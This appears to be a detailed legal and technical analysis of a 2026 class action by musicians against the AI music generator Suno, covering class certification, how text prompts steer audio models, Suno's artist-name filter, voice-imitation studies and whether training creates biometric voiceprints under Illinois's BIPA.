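The division isn't entirely convincing by its own criteria. The plaintiffs put Pennsylvania in the core group, but the Pennsylvania statute they quote protects a person whose name or likeness "has commercial value". They also sue under Pennsylvania's common law, which may resolve this problem, but a court would have to check whether each musician needs to prove commercial value.

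### Whether common questions can predominate

A question is common if the same evidence can answer it for every class member. The musicians have a good case that much of the evidence about training applies to all of them. Suno collected recordings, converted them into numbers and trained on them in bulk rather than building a separate model for each singer, so the same engineers, code and documents could show what it did with a great many musicians' recordings. Copyright preemption is also largely a common question, even if the answer varies somewhat between states.

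The accusation about name prompts is harder to decide for a whole class. The plaintiffs acknowledge that Suno produces a slightly different song each time. A jury may find that "Paper Bell" evokes Isbell strongly enough, but that is weak evidence of what Suno produces from another member's name. Someone would have to listen to the results for Reichel, Loveless and perhaps thousands of others, and the answer could change between v5 and v6. The plaintiffs reply that they are using the prompts to prove a general capability, and that Suno built it before anyone typed a name.

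That reply is strongest if storing the attributes is itself unlawful. If the law instead requires Suno to have used an identity that listeners can recognise, Suno will say that recognition differs from one musician to the next. Calle's saxophone and Maines's voice would not be equally easy to identify. Some musicians may also have licensed their names or voices in old contracts, which would make consent another individual question.

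*Asacol* helps the musicians on standing but could hurt them on class certification. The First Circuit reversed certification in that case because about 10 per cent of the class had suffered no injury and the plaintiffs had no manageable way to identify them. Suno can make the same objection if it can show that its software accepts the names of many musicians whose recordings it never used. Reliable records of the training data would be the musicians' best defence.

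Damages also vary, because Taylor Swift's name is worth more than a local blues singer's. This doesn't necessarily defeat a class, because courts can decide liability together and calculate losses later. Some of the laws, including BIPA, provide fixed sums, which would make the calculation easier. The musicians propose that each class member get the most generous remedy available, but that nobody collect twice for the same use under different states' laws.

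Claims on behalf of dead musicians unavoidably raise individual questions. A court would need to know where each musician lived, when they died and who now owns the right, as the Colón and Moore examples show. The plaintiffs largely concede this by leaving ownership to a later stage, possibly before a special master, an outside expert whom the judge appoints to handle part of a case.

The fallback is also uncertain, because federal appeals courts disagree about whether a judge can use Rule 23(c)(4) to certify selected issues when individual questions dominate the claim as a whole. The more restrictive courts fear that lawyers could otherwise keep removing difficult issues until only common ones remained. Courts that allow it see a benefit in deciding an important question once. The First Circuit does not appear to have settled the point.

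In the first complaint, the musicians seek both an injunction and damages under Rule 23(b)(3), which requires that common questions predominate. They could have sought the injunction under Rule 23(b)(2), which covers conduct affecting all class members and has no such requirement. If they kept to Rule 23(b)(3) and failed to show predominance, they could lose the class-wide injunction as well as class-wide damages, unless Kelley let them change their approach.

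## How a music generator connects a name with a sound

A music generator learns from recordings paired with text. If a musician's name appears often enough in that text, the generator can learn which sounds tend to accompany it, and typing the name in a prompt will then steer the music towards those sounds. The musicians say Suno's models learned to evoke them in this way. Suno says it does not use artist names as a category of training metadata (the descriptive text that comes with a recording), and that a filter keeps them out of prompts.

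Suno has not published the design of its models, and Isbell and the other plaintiffs concede that its exact steps are "not completely discernible from public information". They describe a typical system and infer that Suno's works the same way. In such a system, the developer collects recordings and text, compresses the sound into short sequences of numbers, trains a model to predict those numbers from the text, and turns the predictions back into sound. That outline is probably roughly right for Suno, but it is harder to determine which text Suno used.

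### Collecting recordings and text

The most detailed public evidence about Suno's training data comes from a hacker who breached the company and gave its source code to 404 Media, a technology news site. According to the site's July 2026 article, *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, the code appears to date from 2023 and 2024. The code lists YouTube Music, Deezer, the lyrics site Genius and several stock-music libraries as sources. The two largest datasets were "ytm_tagged", with 152,162 hours of audio, and "youtube_music", with 113,879. The nine datasets listed by 404 Media total about 382,000 hours, or more than 43 years of audio.

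The name "ytm_tagged" suggests that those recordings came with labels, but 404 Media doesn't report what the labels were. They could have been genres, moods or performers' names. If they were names, the file would be strong evidence for the musicians, at least about Suno's early models.

Suno's code also searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to isolate the vocals, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*. Isolated vocals would help a model learn to sing, and perhaps to reproduce a particular voice. But the model would still need text that identified the singer to connect that voice with a name.

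Suno replied that the breach mainly involved code it no longer uses. The oldest model in the musicians' tests, v4.5, came out in May 2025, so the leaked code may not show how Suno trained any of the models they tested. But Suno has acknowledged in court that it trained on tens of millions of recordings, and in its response to the leak it said it had used "publicly available music files and related metadata".

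### Compressing the sound

Digital audio is a long list of air pressure measurements. At the usual professional rate of 48,000 measurements a second, a three-minute song has 8.6 million of them in each stereo channel, far too many for a model to predict easily one at a time. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital (*Suno's Mikey Shulman*) that the company began with this kind of raw sound wave and built in no music theory, not even the 12 notes of the Western scale.

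The plaintiffs infer that Suno compresses audio with a neural codec, a trained model that converts sound into a short sequence of numbers and back. A codec's encoder summarises each brief slice of sound, its quantizer replaces each summary with a few whole numbers called audio tokens, and its decoder rebuilds the sound from the tokens. During training, the developer runs millions of recordings through all three parts, compares each result with the original and adjusts the codec's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it does, to reduce the difference.

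The plaintiffs say that a codec cuts 48,000 measurements a second to "just 150". They name EnCodec as a comparable system, and *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022), by Défossez and colleagues at Meta, gives the same figure for it. EnCodec's version for 48 kHz stereo music starts a new frame, or slice of sound, every 320 measurements, which makes 150 frames a second.

But 150 is the number of frames, and each frame carries several tokens. EnCodec uses up to 16 per frame, so a second of music can take 2,400 tokens. Each token is one of 1,024 options and takes 10 bits, for a total of 24,000 bits a second. Uncompressed 16-bit stereo takes 1,536,000 bits a second. With 16 tokens per frame, EnCodec shrinks the data 64-fold, whereas a reader would infer a 320-fold reduction from the plaintiffs' two numbers.

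### The chessboard example

To explain the quantizer, the plaintiffs imagine a teaspoon of salt spilled on a chessboard. Naming one of the 64 squares, such as c6, gives the rough location of a grain. If each square contains a smaller chessboard, a second square, such as f2, locates the grain more precisely. With four nested boards, an address such as c6-f2-e3-g6 identifies one of 64⁴ = 16,777,216 positions.

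On a board 40 centimetres wide, the squares would shrink from 5 centimetres to about 6 millimetres, then to 0.8 and finally to 0.1 millimetres, narrower than a typical grain of table salt. Nesting also saves memory, because four boards with 64 squares each need only 256 reference points, while a single board with 16.8 million squares would need 16.8 million.

Engineers call the method residual vector quantization. The encoder summarizes each frame as a point in a space with many dimensions, 128 in EnCodec's case. The quantizer finds the nearest entry in its first codebook, a learned list of reference points. It subtracts that entry from the original point, finds the nearest match for the remainder, or residual, in a second codebook, and repeats the process with the other codebooks. The decoder adds the chosen entries together to approximate the original point. Early codebooks capture the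 rough shape of the sound, and later ones add finer detail, which can include the texture of a voice.

The plaintiffs call the entire four-square address one token, but engineers usually count each choice from a codebook as a token, so this example has four.

Each token describes a few thousandths of a second of sound, whoever made it, but the plaintiffs also describe the tokens as though each musician had a place among them. They write that the tokens can express whatever was in the training set, and that anything else "cannot" be expressed. This is wrong, and it conflicts with their own statement that a trained codec can compress any song. A codec that had never processed an Isbell record could still compress one, much as an alphabet can spell a name that nobody has written before.

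A codec of this kind also receives no text, so it can't learn singers' names. Its tokens could still measure a voice closely enough to count as voiceprints under BIPA, but that is a separate question. The connection between "Jason Isbell" and a sound has to come from the next stage.

### Training a model on tokens and text

According to the plaintiffs, Suno then trains a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the tokens. A chatbot's model predicts the next piece of a text, and a music transformer predicts the next audio token. In training, it receives the text that goes with a recording and the tokens so far, and it estimates

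P(next token | text, earlier tokens),

the probability of each possible next token given both. The developer then adjusts the transformer's weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. After many rounds of this on millions of recordings, the text has a large influence on the predictions. "Salsa" makes tokens for congas and brass more likely, and "a cappella" makes tokens for a drum kit less likely.

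A name can work in the same way. If hundreds of Isbell's recordings came with his name, the model could lower its error by learning what they have in common, including his voice. A transformer spreads what it learns over weights that it also uses for everyone else's music. The plaintiffs call the name a "retrieval key" and describe a "vast database" of tokens, which wrongly suggests that Suno looks up a stored file on each musician, though they acknowledge that the model does not use the old recordings when it makes a new song. Their point doesn't depend on a database, because if typing a name reliably moves the music towards one person's voice, the weights contain that association in some form.

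The association would be stronger for some musicians than for others. A star has many recordings under their own name, but much of Calle's playing is on other people's albums, where the accompanying text would usually name the star. A model could therefore be trained on many recordings of Calle's saxophone that rarely come with his name.

When a customer types a prompt, the transformer picks a token, adds it to the sequence and predicts the next one, repeating this until the song is complete. The decoder then turns the tokens into sound. The transformer normally picks at random among the more likely tokens, so the same prompt produces a different song each time.

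Suno may not use this exact design. According to *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026), some song generators predict tokens one after another, others use diffusion, which starts with noise and gradually removes it, and some combine the two. The difference matters little for the musicians' argument, because text guides the sound in all of them.

| Step | Public information about Suno | What the plaintiffs infer |
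|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Tens of millions from the open internet | Their own recordings are among them |
| Text | "Related metadata", but no category for artist names, according to Suno | Suno paired recordings with performers' names |
| Compression | Suno began with the raw sound wave | It uses a neural codec similar to EnCodec |
| Generation | A text prompt produces a song | A transformer predicts audio tokens and has musicians' identities in its weights |

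### How a model could learn names without an artist category

Suno has described its policy on artist names in two slightly different ways. In July 2026, responding to the leak, it said it did not use artist names "as a category of training metadata". Shulman (2026) went further in August, writing in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that Suno "intentionally chose not to use artist names in our training metadata", according to Interspace Music's *Suno Publishes Principles for Responsible AI Music, New Anti-Fraud Tools*.

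Under the July wording, Suno could have left out the field marked "artist" and still trained on text full of artists' names. A concert video on YouTube typically has the performer's name in its title, and often in the description and viewers' tags. To keep names out, Suno would have had to remove them from this text or replace the text with descriptions generated from the recordings by a separate AI model. The plaintiffs mention such models as a possible source of Suno's text. These descriptions, such as "male country singer with acoustic guitar", would normally not include the singer's name.

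Even a thorough clean-up wouldn't necessarily stop names from working, because song generators often use a language model that another developer has trained on ordinary text. That text will have described Isbell as an Americana songwriter from Alabama. The model can therefore treat his name much like the words "Americana songwriter", and the part of the system that makes the sound needs only to have learned what Americana sounds like. A generator built this way could produce a suitable song from Isbell's name even if Suno had never labelled one of his recordings with it.

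A model trained only on text about Isbell would be much worse at reproducing his voice than one trained on recordings labeled with his name. Articles may mention his Southern accent, but a model can't learn exactly how he sounds from text. If prompts with his name consistently produce his voice, and prompts that only describe him don't, Suno's model has probably learned from recordings labeled with his name.

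This distinction undermines one of the plaintiffs' inferences. Given Michael Jackson's name, Suno produced two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk", with a white glove in the picture and the glove and the moonwalk in the lyrics. The plaintiffs argue that the model would have no reason to know such details unless Suno had trained it to. But any general-purpose language model could supply them, and one may well have written the title and lyrics. The details show that some part of Suno's product linked Jackson's name to the glove and the moonwalk, but not that it had learned his voice.

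### The name filter

Suno's filter is supposed to keep musicians' names from reaching the music model. It used to reject them outright. In a tutorial video from February 2026, a user entered "foo fighters" and Suno refused to make a song, told the user that the tags contained an artist's name and asked for different tags.

By the time of the first complaint, Suno had switched to replacing artists' names with similar styles, as it did with Taylor Swift's. Klein reported an example from Suno's motion to dismiss, in which "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". Udio, a rival music generator, has done the same. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025), a study of songs from both services, found that Udio had turned "Bach" into "classical music, baroque music".

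The plaintiffs see the substitution as an admission, because Suno can't suggest suitable styles for Duran Duran without recognising the name. That is true, but the filter could do this with a simple table of famous names and their genres, so its suggestions are poor evidence about the music model. If the filter worked every time, the model would receive three genre labels and never the name.

Suno's filter clearly doesn't catch every name. When the plaintiffs typed "Ed Calle" and "Guy Forsyth", Suno used those names as the song titles, and in a song generated from the rapper Common's legal name, the vocalist sang "Lonnie Rashid Lynn" in the chorus. So the names must have reached at least the part of the product that writes titles and lyrics. Perhaps the filter relies on a list of well-known names. When Suno launched v6 in September, its chief product officer, Jack Brody, still said that it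 blocked direct requests for the likeness of what Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) calls a "known artist". The plaintiffs also allege that users can easily evade the filter and that some of Suno's paid promoters teach them how.

### What the musicians got from their own names

The first complaint includes more than 20 demonstrations on v4.5, v5 and v5.5. These are among the most important.

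| Name prompt | What Suno produced | Resemblance the plaintiffs claim |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Isbell | "Paper Bell", Americana with acoustic guitar | His clear voice and country twang |
| Camper Van Beethoven | "Quirky late-1980s alternative rock" with some accordion and fiddle | The band's playful lyrics and sound |
| Ed Calle | Two Latin jazz songs, one with "ad-lib sax stabs between lines" | His saxophone, with palm trees for his home state of Florida |
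| Buddy Guy | "South Side Shuffle" (v4.5) and "Stone Blues in My Shoes" (v5.5), both Chicago blues | His guitar attack, vocal timbre and phrasing |
| The Chicks | "Tailgate Dust" (v5) and "Feather Count" (v5.5), both country-pop | Prominent fiddle and layered female harmonies |

Some of the matches are quite specific. The description of the Camper Van Beethoven song names the right decade and two instruments the band has used (also reported in Bland, 2026, *Jason Isbell Sues Suno Alleging AI System Is Using Musicians’ Identities*). The plaintiffs point out that a 1988 *New York Times* review describes the band in similar terms. That comparison also helps Suno, because a model could have learned the description from reviews.

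In the Chicks' example, the plaintiffs also used Voices, a feature of Suno's Pro plan that lets a customer save the vocals from one song and use them in another. They saved the vocals from "Feather Count" and entered the slogan "Have you driven a Ford lately" as lyrics. Suno produced two jingles, 24 and 22 seconds long, with the same fiddle, harmonies and country sound. The plaintiffs then did the same with a slogan for the fast-food chain Popeyes and got jingles of 18 and 25 seconds.

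This demonstration is the closest to a traditional publicity case, in which a company uses a celebrity's voice to sell something. It shows that a customer can turn a voice from a Suno song into an advertisement with very little effort, but it doesn't show that the voice belongs to The Chicks. The saved vocals can't be closer to the band's than those in "Feather Count", and nobody has published a test of how close those were.

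### A guess at the genre or an imitation of the singer

Most of the details in these examples concern genre, period and instruments. They are good evidence that Suno's product often connects a musician's name with the right kind of music, but much weaker evidence that it imitates the musician's voice or playing, because a text model could supply them all.

Sometimes a name alone suggests a genre. "Israel Kamakawiwoʻole" is recognisably Hawaiian, so a model could generate a ukulele part from the name even if it had learned nothing about the singer. "Calle" is Spanish for "street" and might lead a model to generate Latin music, though not to include a saxophone. The lyrics of "Feather Count" include "Chicks, chicks, you got me humming", which suggests that Suno processed the band's name partly as an ordinary noun.

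Jon Langford is a better example because nothing in his name suggests a mixture of punk and country, yet Suno returned that unusual mixture in both v5 and v5.5. The two Chicago rappers, Common and Chief Keef, come closest to a controlled comparison. Common's legal name produced reflective hip-hop with soul samples, while Chief Keef's produced the harsh, ominous style known as drill. Suno must have used more than their city and the word "rap" to tell them apart. But any music encyclopedia would describe their different styles, so a good guess from text could still explain the result.

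Only a few examples depend heavily on a voice. The plaintiffs say they heard Guy's timbre, Tom Waits's growl and Héctor Lavoe's nasal tone, and that Suno got much closer to Waits in v5.5 than in v4.5. They may be right, but they knew whose name had been used to generate each song, and people who expect to hear a certain singer are more likely to hear that singer.

The filter rejected Lavoe's name, but Suno still returned a salsa song in which the plaintiffs heard him. If Suno's account of the filter is correct, the model received only style labels, so either those labels were enough to produce Lavoe's voice or the plaintiffs heard him in a generic salsa singer. It is also possible that the account is wrong and some form of his name got through. A court can't tell from the song alone which explanation is right.

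The plaintiffs also chose which examples to include. They say they have dozens more on file, but they don't say how many names they tried or how many produced music they couldn't use as an example. Without those figures, readers can't estimate how reliably a name produces the matching sound.

Universal and Sony ran a different test for their copyright case. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes 29 Suno songs that resemble Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and 10 that resemble "Rock Around the Clock" by Bill Haley & His Comets, and it includes scores that show the same notes in the same places. This is firmer evidence than an impression of a voice, because a reader can check each note. But the labels supplied the original lyrics and descriptions of the style, and they say only that their method "sometimes" reveals what Suno trained on. Their results suggest that the model had learned those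 songs, including their melodies. The scores do little to prove Isbell's claim that a name alone produces a performer's sound across new songs.

### Studies of imitation in other generators

Academic researchers have run more systematic tests, mostly on models whose inner workings they can examine. In *The Name-Free Gap*, Nagarajan and Dong (2025) used the smallest version of MusicGen, an open model from Meta. For both the pop singer Billie Eilish and the pianist Ludovico Einaudi, they generated 10 clips from a plain description of the music, 10 from the same description plus the artist's name, and 50 from the description plus details such as "breathy lead timbre" and "sub-bass pulses".

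The researchers used the same random starting points for all three kinds of prompt, so only the words differed. They then used two audio-analysis models to turn each clip into a list of numbers, and measured how close the clip was to 15 real excerpts by that artist.

In most comparisons, adding the artist's name brought the music closest to the artist, and name-free details had much of the same effect. But on one measure for Eilish, the details gave the best match, and adding her name gave a slightly worse match than the plain description. Details written for one artist also improved the match with that artist more than with the other.

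That last check can't distinguish an individual's style from a genre, because Eilish and Einaudi make very different music. Almost any description of whispery electronic pop would fit her better than him. Meta also removed vocals from MusicGen's training data, so Eilish's name did not produce a convincing copy of her voice. Nagarajan and Dong used no human listeners and acknowledge that their measurements can't replace them.

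The study does raise a problem for Suno's filter, because removing a name may not prevent imitation if a detailed description can have much of the same effect. Coelho (2025), in *The Artist is Present*, reached a similar conclusion about commercial text-to-audio systems after using combinations of descriptive tags to produce music close to that of Bon Iver, Philip Glass and others. Much depends on how detailed Suno's substitutes are, and "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock" fits hundreds of bands besides Duran Duran.

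Vohra and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on ACE-Step 1.5, an open song generator, and used no artist names. They collected the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs, 20 by each of 100 artists in five genres, and disguised any mention of the artist's own name. They fed the lyrics to the model, recorded its internal activity, and trained a simple classifier to guess from that activity which artist's lyrics the model had received.

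The classifier was right 34.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for random guessing among 100 artists. A classifier that looked only at word frequencies was right 8.5 per cent of the time. Genre didn't explain all of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and chance. Among 20 artists within a single genre, where chance is 5 per cent, accuracy ranged from 33.8 per cent for country to 58.5 per cent for hip-hop.

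Much less of this carried over into the songs. A classifier using measurements of the finished audio identified the artist behind the lyrics 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 44.9 per cent for the original recordings.

| Artists compared | Chance | Generated songs | Original recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1% | 10.9% | 44.9% |
| 20 in hip-hop | 5% | 18.0% | 44.5% |
| 20 in rock | 5% | 20.8% | 65.9% |
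| 20 in R&B | 5% | 16.5% | 51.0% |
| 20 in country | 5% | 14.5% | 55.8% |
| 20 in pop | 5% | 12.8% | 41.3% |

Vohra and colleagues trained and tested the classifier for generated songs on generated songs, so these numbers don't measure how often ACE-Step imitates singers. The classifier's success means that songs made from one artist's lyrics have something in common, which might be their rhythm or even the sounds of the words. The songs need not resemble the artist's records. The researchers accordingly define an artist's identity only as the label attached to the lyrics.

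Their other result suggests that a model's output can become more like a particular song while sounding less like its singer. When ACE-Step generated a caption from the lyrics before generating the music, a program for recognising cover versions found the original song among its top 10 matches 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent without the caption and 0.5 per cent by chance. But the artist became slightly harder to identify from the audio, and in informal listening the voice often seemed wrong.

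These three studies make it plausible that a generator can pick up information about particular artists even if its metadata has no artist category, which is a significant weakness in Suno's defence. None of them shows that a name prompt makes Suno reproduce an individual's voice.

### Controls and listening tests

In a fair test for Isbell, the testers would set the number of songs in advance, say 20 for each prompt, and keep all of them. They would use the same lyrics every time, so that the words could not reveal which prompt produced a song. They would also record the model version and whether the filter was triggered.

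Testing whether Isbell's name affects Suno's output would require several comparison prompts. An invented name that sounds like a country singer's would show how Suno responds to a name absent from its training data. Names of other male Americana singers would show whether Isbell's name produces anything that theirs don't. The most useful comparison might be Suno's own description of "Paper Bell" without Isbell's name. If that prompt produced equally convincing songs, the name would have added nothing beyond a list of musical traits.

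Listeners who know Isbell's music would then hear five songs without seeing the prompts, one generated from his name and four from the names of similar singers, and choose the one that sounded most like him. Guessing would give an average of 20 correct answers in 100 trials. If the answers were independent, guessing would give 30 or more only about 1 per cent of the time. The same listeners should also try to pick real recordings of Isbell from among recordings of his peers, because a low score on Suno's songs would mean little if they couldn't recognise his own recordings. For Calle, the listeners would probably have to be jazz musicians or devoted fans, and they would judge only the saxophone playing.

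Voice-recognition software could provide a second measure of resemblance. The testers would separate the vocals from the instruments and measure how similar the vocals were to Isbell's. They would have to compare that score with the similarity between Isbell and other real singers of his type, since two men with Southern accents may score fairly high without either imitating the other. A score clearly above those comparisons would establish resemblance, but the court would have to decide whether that resemblance uses Isbell's identity in the legal sense.

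If the case reaches discovery, the musicians may be able to answer part of the question more directly. They could ask Suno to search its training text for their names and to produce logs of the words that reached the music model when someone typed "jason isbell". If his name was in both the training text and the logs, Suno would struggle to argue that the model works only with general descriptions of style.

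## Whether training a music model stores voiceprints

In the BIPA count, the musicians say Suno turned singers' recordings into numbers and labelled those numbers with the singers' names. They call the result voiceprints. BIPA protects voiceprints but doesn't define them, so the count depends largely on whether anything Suno made qualifies as one.

### Voiceprints, recordings and tokens

Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), from a suit over AI voice cloning, calls a voiceprint "a mathematical signature of the acoustic features unique to that voice". In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a case about face scans, a federal judge in Chicago explained that a biometric identifier is the set of measurements, not the medium they are taken from. So Isbell's albums contain no voiceprints, although software could make one from any of them.

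A system that processes singing can produce several kinds of data, some tied much more closely to one person than others.

| Type of data | What it contains | Connection to one person |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recording | The sound of one performance | A listener may recognise the singer, but nobody has measured anything |
| Speaker embedding | A few hundred numbers that summarise a voice | Very close, because its only purpose is to tell people apart |
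| Audio token | A code for a tiny slice of sound | It mixes the voice with the words, notes and instruments |
| Model weight | One of the many numbers that determine what a model does | Everyone's recordings help to set it |

A speaker embedding that is made to recognize speakers and stored under a name is clearly a voiceprint. The musicians have to persuade Judge Kelley that Suno's tokens or weights are similar enough to count as voiceprints too.

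### How speaker verification compares two voices

Speaker verification software estimates whether two recordings contain the same person's voice. Some banks use it to check callers' identities, and the musicians cite Wells Fargo's version as an example of what they mean by a voiceprint.

To build such a system, developers train a neural network on recordings of thousands of people, labelled by speaker. The network learns to identify the speaker regardless of the words, by relying on what stays constant in a voice. The developers then remove the final layer, which identifies the training speakers, and use the output of an earlier layer as the embedding. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used design from 2020, reduces a clip of any length to 192 numbers.

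The finished system then works in four steps:

1. A customer enrols by speaking, and the system stores the embedding under the customer's name.
2. Someone calls and claims to be that customer, and the system computes an embedding of the caller's voice.
3. The system calculates how similar the two embeddings are.
4. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system accepts the caller.

A common score is the cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b, it is

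(a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers and Isbell's enrolled voice were (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new clip at (0.8, 0.6, 0) would score 0.96, and a clip at (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would accept only the clip that scored 0.96.

A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but rejects more genuine customers. On a standard test using celebrity interviews, ECAPA-TDNN wrongly accepted less than 1 per cent of impostors and wrongly rejected less than 1 per cent of genuine speakers, with the threshold set to make the two rates equal. Songs are harder because singers hold notes and range widely in pitch, and their voices are mixed with instruments and studio effects.

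### Whether labelled tokens do the same job

Isbell and the other plaintiffs describe voice verification as taking a clip, indexing it by name and storing it so that it can be used to identify a second clip. They say Suno did the same with a vast quantity of voice data. But their description leaves out the embedding, which a verification system uses to identify the voice. Storing recordings under singers' names isn't enough to make a verification system, since a record shop does that too.

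A neural codec has to preserve the words, the tune and the sound of the room to rebuild a song, whereas a speaker recogniser discards them. If Isbell sang the same line twice, the recogniser's two embeddings would probably be close together, but the codec's two token sequences could differ in many places, because small changes in timing or loudness affect which codebook entry is nearest. Counting matching tokens would therefore be a poor way to identify the singer.

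Someone could still decode the tokens and run a speaker recogniser on the sound, or train a recogniser that reads tokens directly. That would show only that the tokens retain information about the voice, as an MP3 file does. If the possibility of making a voiceprint counted as storing one, every music library in Illinois would be a biometric database.

The musicians have a better argument about the transformer, the model that learned to predict tokens from text. They write that an AI model can use data on this scale to match an unidentified voice to its owner, and in principle a music generator can do so. Given an unaccompanied vocal, an engineer could pair it with each of a thousand names and see which name made the model find that recording most probable. By Bayes' rule,

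P(name | tokens) ∝ P(tokens | name) × P(name),

so a model that has learned how each named singer sounds can also guess who is singing. This would work only if the names were in Suno's training text, which Suno denies, at least as a category of metadata. The engineer would also have to check that the model was recognising the voice rather than a Southern accent or a style of melody. Nobody has published such a test of Suno's models.

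Suno may also have used an ordinary speaker recogniser while preparing its data, for instance to group recordings by singer. No public evidence shows that it did, but if the musicians found stored speaker embeddings in discovery, they would hardly need their theory about tokens.

### What BIPA requires

Illinois passed BIPA in 2008, largely because people cannot replace stolen biometric data as they can a stolen password. The act defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It separately covers "biometric information", meaning information based on one of those identifiers and used to identify someone.

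BIPA's list of biometric identifiers doesn't include the sound of an instrument, so a saxophonist like Calle would have no BIPA claim for his playing even if he lived in Illinois.

Section 15 of the act sets out a company's duties.

| Part of section 15 | The rule | What the musicians allege |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Publish a written policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys them | Suno never published one |
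| (b) | Before collecting the data, state in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release | Suno told nobody and asked nobody |
| (c) | Do not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data | Suno used the voiceprints to build its product |
| (d) | Do not disclose the data without consent or a legal reason | The count recites this rule but describes no disclosure |
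| (e) | Protect the data with reasonable care, and at least as well as other sensitive information | Suno does not give them that protection |

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person doesn't need to show further harm, such as identity theft or lost income. This helps musicians who would struggle to prove what Suno's training cost them.

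In a case about face data, Google (2024) argued that to claim a violation of the ban on profiting, the plaintiffs had to allege that the data was exchanged with or disclosed to a third party for financial benefit. Several courts have read the ban similarly. Suno's customers pay for songs and never receive anyone's voice measurements, so the musicians would have to argue that Suno sells access to the voiceprints by selling access to a model that contains them.

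### What the musicians have to prove

The BIPA count depends on five claims, and Suno can contest each one. Press accounts of its motion to dismiss don't report its arguments about voiceprints, but other companies' defences are a reasonable guide to what those arguments might be. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) showed a dozen BIPA suits against AI companies in May, ten of them in the federal court for northern Illinois.

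Few of the claims in those suits have much precedent. Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, called creators' BIPA claims novel and said they could let plaintiffs avoid the fair-use defence, according to the ABA Journal article *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*. No reported ruling has decided whether training a music generator creates voiceprints.

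#### Suno measured their voices

The musicians allege that Suno computed pitch contours, formant structure (the resonances of a singer's throat and mouth), harmonic balance, breath dynamics and timing patterns. A typical codec's tokens carry information about all of these, since the decoder needs that information to rebuild the voice. But the codec doesn't calculate each feature separately, so Suno can argue that this is compression, not measurement.

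Google has raised a related objection in a suit by journalists, voice actors and audiobook narrators. According to Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, Google argues that the complaint doesn't specify which recordings the company trained on and gives no real facts to show that it extracted voiceprints. Isbell and his co-plaintiffs are vulnerable on voiceprint extraction because they inferred Suno's methods from comparable systems. They are less vulnerable on the training recordings because Suno has admitted using tens of millions of them, though the Illinois singer Ike Reilly may eventually have to show that his were included.

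An older case, *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, helps the musicians. A customer said that an AI voice assistant at drive-through restaurants collected voiceprints while taking orders. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, the judge dismissed the part of the claim about disclosure to others but let the rest proceed. McDonald's used the assistant to sell food, so a company can face a BIPA claim even if it had no obvious interest in who was speaking.

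The fact that Suno used recordings and never met the singers does little to help its defense. BIPA excludes photographs from its definition of a biometric identifier, yet courts have repeatedly applied it to face scans that companies made from photographs. By the same logic, a voiceprint made from a recording should count as a biometric identifier.

#### The measurements can identify a singer

This is probably the hardest part of the count to prove. The federal appeals court in California held in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) that BIPA covers only data that can identify a person. Facebook had turned the faces in users' photographs, including those of people without accounts, into strings of numbers called face signatures. The court found that BIPA did not protect the face signatures of people without accounts because those signatures could not identify them.

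A judge in Illinois reached a similar result that June in a suit against X, formerly Twitter. X's software looked for nudity by converting photographs into digital signatures, called hashes, and comparing them with other images. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (2024) reports that the claim failed because the software did not perform facial recognition and the hash could not re-identify the man who sued. Suno could argue that its tokens are the audio equivalent because they are numbers it computed for another purpose and they identify nobody.

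The comparison isn't perfect, because a codec can turn tokens back into a recognisable voice. But if the musicians stress that the tokens reproduce the sound, they risk making the tokens seem more like a recording, which is not a voiceprint.

The most useful rulings for the musicians come from *Delgado v. Meta*, in which an Illinois woman says Meta collected her voiceprint when she used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) first considered Meta's argument that she had described only a voice recording. Judge Susan Illston let the case continue, relying partly on Meta's privacy notice and patents, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*. Meta had objected that owning a patent doesn't mean using the invention.

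Meta then sought summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence before trial. It argued that BIPA doesn't cover "mere voice recordings" and that it had never used the plaintiff's recordings to identify her, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*. Illston denied the motion in June 2026. She found a factual dispute over whether Meta's voice-processing systems, together with its account data, could identify users by their voices (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio*).

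If that reading of BIPA is right, a company can be liable for data that could identify someone even if it never tried to identify anyone. The reference to account data also supports the musicians' emphasis on labels, because a voice measurement that doesn't identify anyone on its own may do so once a name is attached. Suno's policy on artist names therefore matters here too, since without the names Suno would have much better grounds for comparing its tokens to X's hashes.

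#### Suno stored the measurements

The consent rule covers collecting or "otherwise obtain[ing]" a voiceprint, so Suno could break it without storing one. Storage matters more for the retention policy requirement and the ban on profiting, which apply to a company "in possession" of the data.

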